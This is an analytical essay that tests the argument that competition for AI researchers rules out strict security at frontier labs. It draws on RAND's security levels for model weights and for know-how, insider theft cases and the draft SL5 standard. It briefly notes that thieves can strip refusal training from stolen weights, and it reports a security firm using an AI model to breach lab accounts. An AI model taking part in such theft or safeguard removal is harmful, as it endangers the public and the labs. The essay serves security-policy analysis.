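# Competition for AI Talent as an Argument Against Strict Lab Security

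## What strict lab security means and why experts ask for it

Frontier developers, often just called labs, are the few companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest current level of capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Security specialists, policy researchers and some former lab employees want the labs to guard their work roughly as a government guards military secrets, with isolated computers, background checks, and rules that let employees see only what their jobs require. A common reply is that no lab can do this alone, because enough of its researchers would leave for rivals with looser rules that it would fall behind.

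That reply is the talent argument. Its strength depends partly on what strict security involves, since a measure that researchers never notice can't drive them away. It also depends on how much protection the labs need.

### What a thief would want

Training a large model produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and whoever copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a copied model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that such models process). Both models are long superseded, but training a model still costs far more than running a copy. A thief skips the data, the research and the training bill, and needs only enough computing power to run the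 model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights themselves may reveal. Nobody then monitors what the thief does with the model. The thief can also remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on lab security, pointed out in a talk (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

Some features of weights help a defender. The file is terabytes in size, so copying it takes time and leaves traces. Few people need to read the raw numbers, and most work with a model can go through software that returns the model's answers without exposing the file.

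The other target is know-how. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new model architecture, a recipe for cleaning training data, and a way to run a finished model cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance, a roughly threefold gain each year.

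A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't confine know-how that way, because the same training recipe may be in code, a design document, a chat thread and several people's memories at once. A leak from any of them is enough to expose it. Some insights are also tiny, and participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study thought a breakthrough such as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

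A thief needs chips, data and capable engineers to turn a stolen insight into a model, so insights are probably less useful to a terrorist group than weights, though the group could sell the insights. A well-equipped rival or a state can gain more from insights than from weights, because a better training method improves every model it builds afterwards.

Some of a lab's insights are in its researchers' heads, which ties security to the job market. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count former employees among the routes by which know-how escapes. If strict rules did push researchers out to a rival, their departures would themselves be leaks. But anyone who leaves, for whatever reason, takes more know-how from a lab where everyone can see everything than from one that restricts access.

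### RAND's five levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed about thirty experts from national security agencies, the security industry and frontier AI companies. The team listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and physical entry. It then asked how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It defined five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop, from SL1 for the weakest to SL5 for the strongest.

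| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough upper scale of one operation | Examples of what the level adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or one employee with good access | Fewer people with access, hardened interfaces, an insider-threat programme |
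| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand specialists, several years, $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The definition of SL5, the highest level, is more tentative than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations of the kind it is meant to stop. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, because some of the equipment did not exist, parts of the work would take years, and a lab would probably need help from the national security agencies.

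"Strict security" here means protection at about SL4 or SL5, or any measures that plainly change how researchers work. The definition starts at about SL4 because RAND expected that level to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it.

RAND's experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2, and at SL3 they argued mainly about details. They disagreed much more deeply about the levels above that, with some thinking the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker and others thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were the ones expected to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some interviewees insisted that weights can't be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible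 or unjustified. Part of RAND's answer was that good interfaces let many people use a model while very few can copy it.

A lab can hardly cite competition for staff to justify skipping SL1 or SL2, which amount to ordinary good practice. At higher levels, where researchers would notice the rules, experts agree least about which ones improve security. A lab that resists a particular SL4 measure may be protecting its recruitment at the expense of security, or it may be declining a measure that adds little security, and RAND's interviews don't show which.

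### Five more levels, for insights

In July 2026 RAND published a matching security scale for know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attackers and asked what it would take to keep an insight from each of them. They drew on a literature scan, a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty experts contributed, ten of whom did not attend in person. The team listed 44 routes by which insights can leak, six of which have no counterpart in the study of weights. To reach one of the insight levels, ISL1 to ISL5, a lab first protects its weights to the appropriate level on the earlier scale and then adds further measures.

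Most of those further measures are forms of compartmentalisation, which means staff see only the projects and information their work requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At ISL3 the lab sets up formal compartments, lists who may enter each one and monitors what passes between them. At ISL4 encryption separates the compartments, so even an employee planted by a foreign intelligence service would reach only one area of research. At ISL5 nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, the work moves to isolated, physically hardened sites, and staff face personal restrictions, including on travel and possibly on where they live.

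Protecting weights burdens a lab's staff differently from protecting insights. Hardware and careful software can provide much of the protection for weights, but to protect insights a lab has to control who talks to whom. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect security at the upper levels to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. They also note that a lab might reasonably choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights. That option greatly weakens the talent argument for anyone who mainly fears the theft of a finished model, but it doesn't help those who worry most about the theft of insights.

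The experts of 2026 agreed strongly that insights should be compartmentalized and that people, whether careless or disloyal, are the main risk. They split over physical measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms, which participants from the intelligence world mostly thought essential and some cybersecurity specialists doubted were worth the money. The experts generally did not deny that strong security is needed or that it disrupts research, whichever point they stressed. They disagreed about whether a given lab's insights are worth that much disruption.

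Neither RAND team told the labs which level to adopt. The 2026 study leaves open whether the spread of a general improvement in AI is bad for society or only for the company that paid for it. Other people are demanding that labs move to the top of the scale soon.

### The public warnings

The best-known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI until the spring of 2024. His complaint grew out of a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The hacker took details of OpenAI's technology from a staff discussion forum but did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. Executives told the staff and the board but not the public, because the hacker had stolen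 no information about customers or partners. They did not inform the FBI either. As far as they knew, the hacker was a private person who wasn't working for another country, so they did not treat the breach as a national security matter. Aschenbrenner then sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to keep its secrets from China and other states. OpenAI later dismissed him. He says the company cited a leak of other information but that the dismissal was politically motivated. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his departure, and it disputes his description of its security.

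Leopold Aschenbrenner made the case in public in June 2024, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak the key breakthroughs on the way to human-level AI to China. He thought protecting know-how was more urgent than protecting model weights, because stealing GPT-4 would do China little good, while the methods for its successors were already being invented. His proposed remedies resemble SL5 and include isolated data centres, security clearances and moving all research into secure government-style facilities. He answered the objection that this would slow American labs down by arguing that the country would gain if every lab accepted the private loss.

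The essay's argument is stronger than its evidence. To describe the state of lab security, Aschenbrenner relied on talk at San Francisco parties, an unnamed security expert's estimate, and the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that China was downloading the labs' work every night, which Andreessen himself called an assumption. Firmer support came from the arrest of a Google engineer and from Google DeepMind's 2024 rating of itself at the bottom of its own security scale, though that rating is weak evidence about DeepMind today. Aschenbrenner's observation about quantitative trading firms bears directly on the talent argument. These firms employ people who could give away the firm's edge in an hour's conversation, yet he wrote that they manage to keep their secrets. So at least some private employers of expensive, knowledgeable staff can protect their secrets without military guards.

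Ten months later, the firm Gladstone AI published *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They also reported insiders' claims from an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights, and that executives at some top labs had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security, though they added that most labs had improved somewhat since then.

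If the claim about weights is true, it is the most serious in the debate, but readers can't check it because the key witnesses are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. The public cases cited to support it include a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, the Google case and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These show that hostile states and dishonest employees try to steal from technology companies, but none shows that a frontier model's weights have left a lab.

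The two warnings are also not clearly independent, since both may well come from the same small circle of worried employees. A researcher told Harris and Harris about a running joke that the researcher's own lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because China was probably spying on all of it. Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

The title of the memo comes from a Reuters report, carried by NDTV in November 2026, that is the most detailed public account of practice inside one lab. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much research documentation sat on GitHub and Slack,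 commercial services for sharing code and messages. Three of the sources said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. The messiness of the shared code may once have protected it, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything, but AI agents can now read through that much material.

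OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store contains neither the weights nor all of the code. It also said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. One source agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. The sources are again anonymous. Their accounts and OpenAI's reply can both be true, because much of what the sources describe is in the past and OpenAI was mostly describing the present.

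These accounts mention speed far more often than staffing as the reason management held back. Some of the employees who complained came away thinking that leaders cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris much the same explanation, but called it a guess. This is closer to the productivity argument, the separate claim that strict security slows the researchers who stay, than to a fear of resignations. Two statements about recruitment weakly support the talent argument. Reuters wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract employees, and in 2024 OpenAI's then head of security, Matt Knight, told the New York Times that the company needed the best minds and would have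 to deal with the risks that came with them.

### What the courts have seen

Two criminal cases provide firmer evidence than anonymous interviews. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When prosecutors first charged him in 2024, the Justice Department said he had taken more than 500 files and had been secretly working for two companies based in China.

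The other case is still an allegation. In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer, and charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Employees had found a recorder hidden in an executive conference room about two days after someone installed it, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors allege that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. They later alleged that a Saudi military official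 had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to fly out of the United States, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

Both men were insiders, and neither case is mainly about stolen weights. RAND puts insiders at SL3, so the court record, taken at face value, supports SL3 much more directly than SL4 or SL5. But a state that recruits or plants an employee is a stronger opponent than a disgruntled engineer acting alone, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect only the compartments of ISL4 and the personnel clearances of ISL5 to do much against it. The public record also leaves out the best attackers almost by definition. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed in 2024 said the vast majority of the top-tier state operations they knew of had never become public. For the same reason, an outsider can't easily tell whether Aschenbrenner was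 right, even though his 24 months ran out in June 2026. The case for strict security therefore rests mostly on what capable states can do and how much a frontier model will be worth to them, and rather little on documented theft.

### Where the labs stand in late 2026

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few very advanced ones might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody states such things publicly. On protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already be applying many of the measures at the lower levels and could probably begin on ISL3 at once.

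Later events fit that picture better than a more optimistic one. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, with the help of an Anthropic model, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code store. An attacker at RAND's third level has ten professionals and several months. Since three people got that far, OpenAI's protection for its general code was probably below ISL3 that summer, though the breach doesn't show how well it protected the separate systems that hold its weights. In late October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said that it had got into Anthropic's systems and read staff channels in which employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic described the exposed data as business contacts and basic account records. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers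 to security work in August, according to one of Reuters' sources. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduces a November post in which OpenAI announced a further internal "security sprint".

In late 2026 the leading labs seem to be somewhere around SL2 to SL3, though none of this evidence amounts to a rating. They also seem to protect know-how less well than weights. Strict security would be at least one large step up, and the talent argument is an objection to that step.

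Some people who want the top level want labs to be able to adopt it later, rather than adopt it now. Thiergart's group of about forty people aims to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, has proposed a national programme with a similar goal, so that the protection would be ready if it became strategically important (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A first draft of the technical requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, lists among its aims that the rules for AI data centres should be "productivity-optimised", so the people designing SL5 are already trying to design it to limit how much it slows researchers down.

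## The talent argument, premise by premise

People tend to make the talent argument in a sentence or two and leave the listener to fill in the steps. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Strict security brings conditions of work that researchers dislike.
2. Enough researchers, or the most valuable ones, dislike these conditions more than they value what the lab offers them.
3. A rival with laxer rules will take them, at little cost to them.
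4. Losing them harms the lab more than the security helps it.

Therefore no lab can impose strict security alone.

Premise 1 is easy to believe. At the top of RAND's scale for know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list limits on travel and housing. One level down, they list a duty to report personal relationships and screening on the way out of secure offices. Few people would choose a job for these measures. But people often keep jobs for decades despite disliking parts of them, so the argument depends on how strongly researchers dislike the measures compared with their other reasons to stay.

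In a hypothetical case, a researcher would want an extra $300,000 a year to accept the new rules (economists call this sum a compensating differential). Leaving the rules aside, she values her present job at $200,000 a year more than a rival's best offer because of her colleagues and the computing power she can use. She would also pay the equivalent of $50,000 a year to avoid the nuisance of moving. Her reasons to stay are worth $250,000 a year, which is less than the $300,000 she would want for accepting the rules, so she leaves. The lab could have kept her with a raise of a little over $50,000, far less than the full $300,000. If the rival had adopted the same rules, its offer would have been worth $300,000 less to her, and she would have stayed without a raise.

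A lab that tightens security has more options than dropping the rules or losing staff, which complicates premise 4. It can pay people more to stay, exempt those whose work touches nothing sensitive, or redesign a rule so that it annoys them less. The harm to weigh against the security benefit is that of the least harmful of these options. Departures do harm labs, and according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026), they can interrupt projects, unsettle the people who remain and leave a company paying repeatedly to recruit from the same small circle.

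The benefit side of premise 4 is harder to assess, partly because security comes in degrees. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this point in an interview collected in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He argued that even if a state can still steal a model, better security may delay the theft by months, and by then the lab could have a better system. If he is right, each improvement in security brings some benefit, and premise 4 could be true of one rule and false of another.

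### What follows if the premises are true

Someone who accepts the premises might conclude that strict security is impossible for a single lab, or only that it puts the lab at a disadvantage, or that nobody should require it of any lab. These conclusions need very different amounts of support.

The claim that strict security is "costly" requires the fewest assumptions. If researchers dislike the rules and at least a few of them have somewhere else to go, the lab will lose some people or pay more to keep them. This counts against strict security only in the way that guards' wages do, as one of its expenses.

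The claim that strict security is "impossible" requires strong versions of all four premises, plus a further condition. Premise 4 as it stands implies only that strict security would do the lab more harm than good, and companies can survive that. Strict security would be impossible only if the lab would lose so many people, or such important ones, that it would no longer be among the leading labs, and no raise, exemption or better-designed rule could prevent this.

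The conclusion that nobody should require strict security doesn't follow from either of the other two, because premise 4 counts only the lab's own gains and losses. When a researcher moves from a strict lab to a lax one, the lax lab gains her work, so the field loses much less than her old employer does. But much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people outside the lab. Premise 4 can therefore be true for each lab and still be false for society. The researcher also takes what she knows to the lax lab, which undoes part of what the strict lab achieved. That is a reason to worry about one lab acting alone, but it doesn't justify leaving every lab lax.

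Aschenbrenner's answer to the objection about speed has the same form. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he called the problem a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's sensible choice leaves all of them worse off. For example, a 10 per cent slowdown might badly hurt one lab, but it would harm the United States far less than having everything stolen.

The argument for common rules works even better for staff than for speed. Rules that bind every lab would still slow them all down, but they would remove the laxer rival in premise 3, so most of the departures should stop. Researchers could still leave for a foreign lab, a university, another industry or a start-up too small for the rules to cover. The conclusion that nobody should require strict security therefore needs a fifth premise, that these exits and any loss of speed would do more harm than the security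 does good for everyone.

So a person can accept the talent argument and still want governments to impose strict security on every lab. A lab that believed the argument would have a reason to ask for such a rule. In the same 80,000 Hours collection, Karnofsky said that governments should set at least minimum security requirements for anyone training frontier models. Someone who thinks a common rule will never come, or will never bind the rivals that matter, can conclude that no lab should adopt strict security at all, rather than just that no lab should adopt it alone, but that political forecast needs its own evidence.

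### Losing time and losing people

The productivity argument is easy to mistake for the talent argument because both conclude that a careful lab falls behind. Two imaginary labs show the difference.

At lab A, researchers work on isolated machines, wait for two signatures before each large experiment, and can't ask the team next door what it has already tried. A project that used to take ten months takes twelve. Nobody resigns, because the staff think the precautions are worth it. At lab B, the new rules concern private life. Employees hand over their bank records, report new relationships and clear foreign holidays with a security officer. Projects still finish on time, but within a year one researcher in ten has gone to a competitor. (Assume that lab B can replace them quickly, at a price.)

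Lab A needs better tools. Harris and Harris recommend investing in "convenience tooling", meaning software and equipment that disrupt researchers' work as little as possible under very high security, perhaps with a government subsidy. Higher pay wouldn't help lab A, since nobody there wants to leave. It might keep staff from leaving lab B, as might a rule that bound lab B's competitors, but better tools wouldn't. If neither lab had rivals, lab B would keep nearly all its staff, while lab A's projects would still take twelve months.

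Real labs would probably have some of both problems, slower work and lost staff. Researchers dislike waiting for approvals, so a slow lab is likely to lose some of them, and a lab that loses good people gets slower. A resignation over slow approvals still belongs to the talent argument, because it depends on a rival with faster ones. But when someone says that security would make a lab fall behind and doesn't mention staff, the more natural reading is lab A, where security slows the work directly.

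### Who has made the argument

By that test, most of the insiders who explain why labs hold back on security are talking about lab A. Will DePue's remark about velocity is one example. Another is the former OpenAI researcher in Harris and Harris, who guessed that the company's leaders had cynically calculated that the government would at most penalize them lightly for weak security, while they would lose their power and their "chance at glory" if they fell behind. He didn't say how security would put them behind. Resignations could be part of it, but nothing he said suggests that.

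Nick Joseph of Anthropic spoke of a "security/productivity tradeoff" in an interview with Rob Wiblin, which is also in the 80,000 Hours collection. His extreme example was a model that only one person may access. Wiblin asked what would happen if Anthropic held back for months or years while less careful companies carried on, and whether it wouldn't have to take the risk or become irrelevant. His scenario resembles the talent argument, with one careful lab, several laxer rivals and a loss that the careful lab can't bear alone, but nobody in it changes jobs. Joseph replied that Anthropic's safety policy had tied its commercial success to its safety measures, which added one more risk to those that any company faces. He treated the problem as a burden, though he allowed that in some cases a company might be unable to train the model at all. Wiblin thought that Anthropic could not solve the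 problem and that all the AI companies together probably couldn't either, so governments would have to help.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about certain drawbacks, including harm to organisational culture. A damaged culture might well drive people away, but the summary of the experts' disagreements doesn't include departures.

Reuters comes closer to lab B when it says, in the story carried by NDTV, that an open research culture helps OpenAI and Anthropic attract employees. But the same sentence also gives a productivity reason for openness, the creativity that leads to breakthroughs, and Reuters doesn't say which reason matters more to the companies. The remark is the reporters' summary, not attributed to a named executive, and it concerns recruitment more than retention.

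Thiergart made both arguments in her talk. She said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of American government programmes would lower productivity too much to be workable. She also said that getting all the frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres would be extremely hard, because none of them want to. This second claim covers premise 1 and much of premise 2, though she didn't say where the engineers would go instead.

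AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* discusses what a government "Manhattan Project for AI" would require, and quotes Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, on recruitment. Ball said that if you tell top engineers to live in rural North Dakota, "they're going to go work at a startup". His remark covers premises 1 to 3, so it comes closer to the whole argument than any of the others. But Ball was discussing a remote government site, a much harsher case than a San Francisco company that restricts access to its code, and the article offers no evidence for his prediction. The remark also doesn't address premise 4, because it doesn't weigh the lost engineers against the security gained.

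Sella Nevo of RAND answered the general worry in the same article. He said SL5 would not put a whole organisation inside a secure facility, because most of a lab's work needs no direct access to the full weights of the frontier model. Only small groups working directly on the frontier models would face the strictest rules, though he admitted that most personnel would not be happy about them. Limiting the rules to these groups should reduce resignations, but their members are probably among the people whose loss would hurt a lab most.

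Nevo's reply also concerns weights, and rules for protecting know-how affect more of a lab. Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that probably only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, but a lab has many breakthroughs, so the total could be large. His list of measures for the highest security includes "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", which would directly undermine premise 3 but also give researchers a strong reason not to join.

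Harris and Harris are more hopeful than Ball about premise 2. They too considered moving a national project far from any city, and they expected some researchers to refuse the relocation and the surveillance. But they wrote that many researchers see this work as a calling, and they suspected that many of the best would accept a great deal of inconvenience "rather than be left behind". Neither their suspicion nor Ball's prediction settles much. Their argument also fits a national project better than a single company, because fear of being left behind keeps people at whichever project seems to be ahead. A strict lab in second place couldn't count on it.

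Executives seem to rarely state the full argument in public. This is only weak evidence against it, because an executive who said publicly that staff would leave over background checks would embarrass them and alarm the government. Some executives may believe the argument but talk about speed instead.

### A smaller pool of people

Another worry sounds like the talent argument but concerns people the lab would turn away, including some who would gladly have accepted the rules. Harris and Harris write that the risk of foreign pressure on staff forces a direct trade-off between security and "technical bench depth". A senior researcher at a leading American lab told them that well over half of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born. Thiergart likewise said that an extremely high proportion of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, some of whom may be irreplaceable in critical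 positions. She also thought government clearance was too slow for the industry.

The usual remedies for the talent argument, higher pay and a common rule for all labs, don't help someone who has failed a background check. A raise can't get that person past the check, and a common rule makes the problem worse by shutting them out of every American lab at once, which may leave a foreign competitor as their best option. The risk of sending rejected people to foreign competitors, unlike the talent argument, can therefore count against requiring strict vetting of everybody.

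How much it counts depends on what happens to people who don't easily pass the vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* rejects a ban on foreign staff and argues that labs can protect national security while recruiting the world's best researchers. For decades, firms that handle export-controlled technology have used technology control plans to manage what their foreign employees can access, and labs could adapt these plans. Harris and Harris want the government to expand a programme that helps its national laboratories hire foreign talent, and to make its clearance process faster and more thorough. These measures would keep more people in the labs, but probably by limiting what some of them may see, which would bring back some compartmentalisation and some of lab A's delays.

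## Which security measures researchers would object to

Strict security measures range from posting a guard outside a data centre to requiring researchers to tell their employer about a new relationship. Researchers would hardly mind the guard, so premise 1 of the talent argument, that strict security brings conditions they dislike, needs to be tested separately for each measure.

The measures in RAND's two studies fall roughly into four groups, based on what a researcher would notice. SL marks the level at which a measure to protect weights first appears, and ISL marks the level for measures to protect know-how.

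| What a researcher notices | Measures for weights | Measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Guarded data centres (SL3), hardware caps on outgoing data (SL4), encryption of models in use (SL4) | Radio shielding and perimeter alarms (ISL4) |
| Slower, more awkward work | Strict lists of permitted software (SL4), a ban on unauthorised devices (SL4) | No personal devices for research (ISL3), no Wi-Fi in secure buildings (ISL4) |
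| Less scientific exchange | Few direct limits | Formal compartments (ISL3), review of publications (ISL4) |
| Intrusion on private life | Occasional tests of employees' integrity (SL4) | Monitoring of behaviour (ISL3), travel rules (ISL4), living quarters on site (ISL5) |

How researchers would react to most of these measures is partly guesswork, and the RAND studies are of limited help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list only one person with expertise in AI research among the twenty experts behind the study of know-how. Security specialists who can judge what would stop a spy may still misjudge what researchers would put up with.

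### Protection inside the data centre

At SL3, guards or locks protect the data centres at all times, and staff regularly sweep the premises for intruders and hidden devices. SL4 adds confidential computing, which keeps a model encrypted even while a chip is working with it. Researchers who send jobs to the data centre from their desks would barely notice these measures and seem unlikely to resign over them. RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step in protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

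It is less clear that caps on outgoing data would spare researchers much trouble. The hardware limits how fast anything can leave the machines that hold the weights, so even a thief in full control of those machines would need too long to copy the file. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, a two-terabyte model would take about 230 days. The experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought a cap would prevent theft without much effect on legitimate work, while others thought it would fail to prevent theft and would severely harm legitimate work. The effect on legitimate work probably depends partly on the job. Text answers from a model are tiny, but someone who records the model's internal activity may need to move a great deal of data.

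A security measure can reduce a lab's productivity even if researchers never see it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and five co-authors, would require each group of machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights to sit in a single facility. Data transfers between facilities would be capped, and any transfer too large for the cap would travel on encrypted disks. The standard acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. If the lab's models fell behind as a result, ambitious researchers might prefer a rival, but the lab's productivity would have suffered before anyone left.

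### Slower and more awkward work

Researchers would immediately notice the rules for their own computers. The network in the SL5 draft has no connection to the internet, and every room with access to that network is a "Red Zone", with soundproofed walls and normally no windows. Nobody may bring in a wireless device, a camera or a microphone, so researchers have to leave their phones outside and can't join video calls from their desks. Public datasets are kept in a separate holding area until they pass automated screening, and a person reviews some or all of what the screening flags.

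The RAND levels add similar restrictions. At SL4, RAND suggests machines as limited as a Chromebook, a laptop that does little beyond running a web browser. At ISL3, researchers need special permission to use USB drives, can browse only approved sites, and must give a reason to get administrator access, which lasts for a limited time. At ISL4, they may not use AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. A frontier developer can host its own assistant, so its staff would lose less than most programmers would, unless the lab considered its newest model too untested to use on sensitive code.

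Each rule is minor, but research is largely trial and error, so small delays add up over many rounds. Automated monitoring will also sometimes lock out people who have done nothing wrong, and they will have to wait for someone to let them back in.

Some researchers would leave over the burden, particularly if a rival offered them the same work without the waiting. But better tools and quicker approvals can reduce most of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that defence contractors and other security-conscious companies in regulated industries already work under measures comparable to ISL3. However, those companies may not need to attract the same people as an AI lab.

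### Fewer colleagues to learn from

ISL3's formal compartments have code names that reveal nothing about their projects, and the list that links names to projects is itself sensitive. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter.

In a lab with strict compartments, a researcher may not even know what the next team is working on. She hears about fewer results, including failures that might have saved her a month, and has fewer people to test ideas with. An internal AI tool can't easily fill the gap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a tool with broad access to the code can show people material from compartments they have no right to enter. The lab therefore has to limit what the tool can access as well, which makes it less useful.

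At ISL4 the lab reviews what staff publish and say to the media, and sets rules for their use of social media. A light review might delay a paper by a few weeks, but a strict one could stop a researcher from building a public reputation. That could help the lab keep its researchers, because rivals may find it harder to judge someone whose best work is secret. But it also gives young researchers who expect this a reason not to join.

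The ISL5 ban on working across the most sensitive compartments is even harsher. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

Limits on which colleagues a researcher may talk to probably harm the work itself the most. A researcher who can't talk to the right colleague might never think of an experiment that a two-day wait for approval would only have delayed. The harm depends heavily on how the lab divides its staff. A compartment that holds the 200 people who work on training methods might feel like an ordinary company, but a compartment of six would not. Researchers would also gain little openness by moving to a rival that keeps its own teams apart for commercial reasons.

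### Checks on private life

Vetting and monitoring may barely affect researchers' daily work. Under *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a lab would place every job in one of five tiers based on its access to the most sensitive models and systems. All staff would fill in a disclosure packet modelled on the SF-86, the long form the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, the lab would also interview employees and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest.

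Higher tiers carry more obligations. People in the third tier report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth also give notice of travel. People in the fifth accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

RAND's security levels for know-how require closer observation of staff at work. At ISL3, software learns each person's normal pattern of access and flags anything unusual, and the lab randomly checks desks and devices. Technicians periodically examine some machines in depth and may take them apart to look for hidden hardware. Because ISL3 also bars personal devices from sensitive work, these inspections cover company machines rather than private phones. Researchers would not object to every measure, since ISL4 includes compulsory holidays, which help reveal irregularities that the absent person was hiding.

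A requirement to report foreign contacts and travel could lead some researchers to leave while barely affecting others. Someone whose parents and old classmates live abroad may have contacts to report throughout the year and a trip home to declare every summer. A colleague with no family abroad may only have to fill in a form at each screening. A survey that found modest average annoyance could therefore miss a small group that was close to resigning.

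The most extreme measures, such as living on site, appear only at ISL5. The law may also rule out some of the others. The SL5 standard lists as an open question whether strict privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring it calls for. If they don't, staff won't resign over that monitoring, but the lab won't get the protection it would provide.

### How the SL5 draft tries to spare researchers

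The SL5 drafters know that researchers might resist, and several of their choices limit the burden. For example, they want labs to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting systems in advance, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Until then, researchers could mostly carry on as they do now.

Another option is to apply the strictest computing rules only in "Weight Enclaves", the isolated parts of the network that hold the most sensitive models. Only digitally signed code that has passed testing may run there. In the rest of the network, researchers can test ideas with code that has not had full human review, as long as it runs in a confined environment.

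Researchers also wouldn't have to live beside the data centre. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would let a lab link a secure office in San Francisco to a distant facility through encrypted connections. This partly addresses Thiergart's own worry that frontier engineers would refuse to move to the desert.

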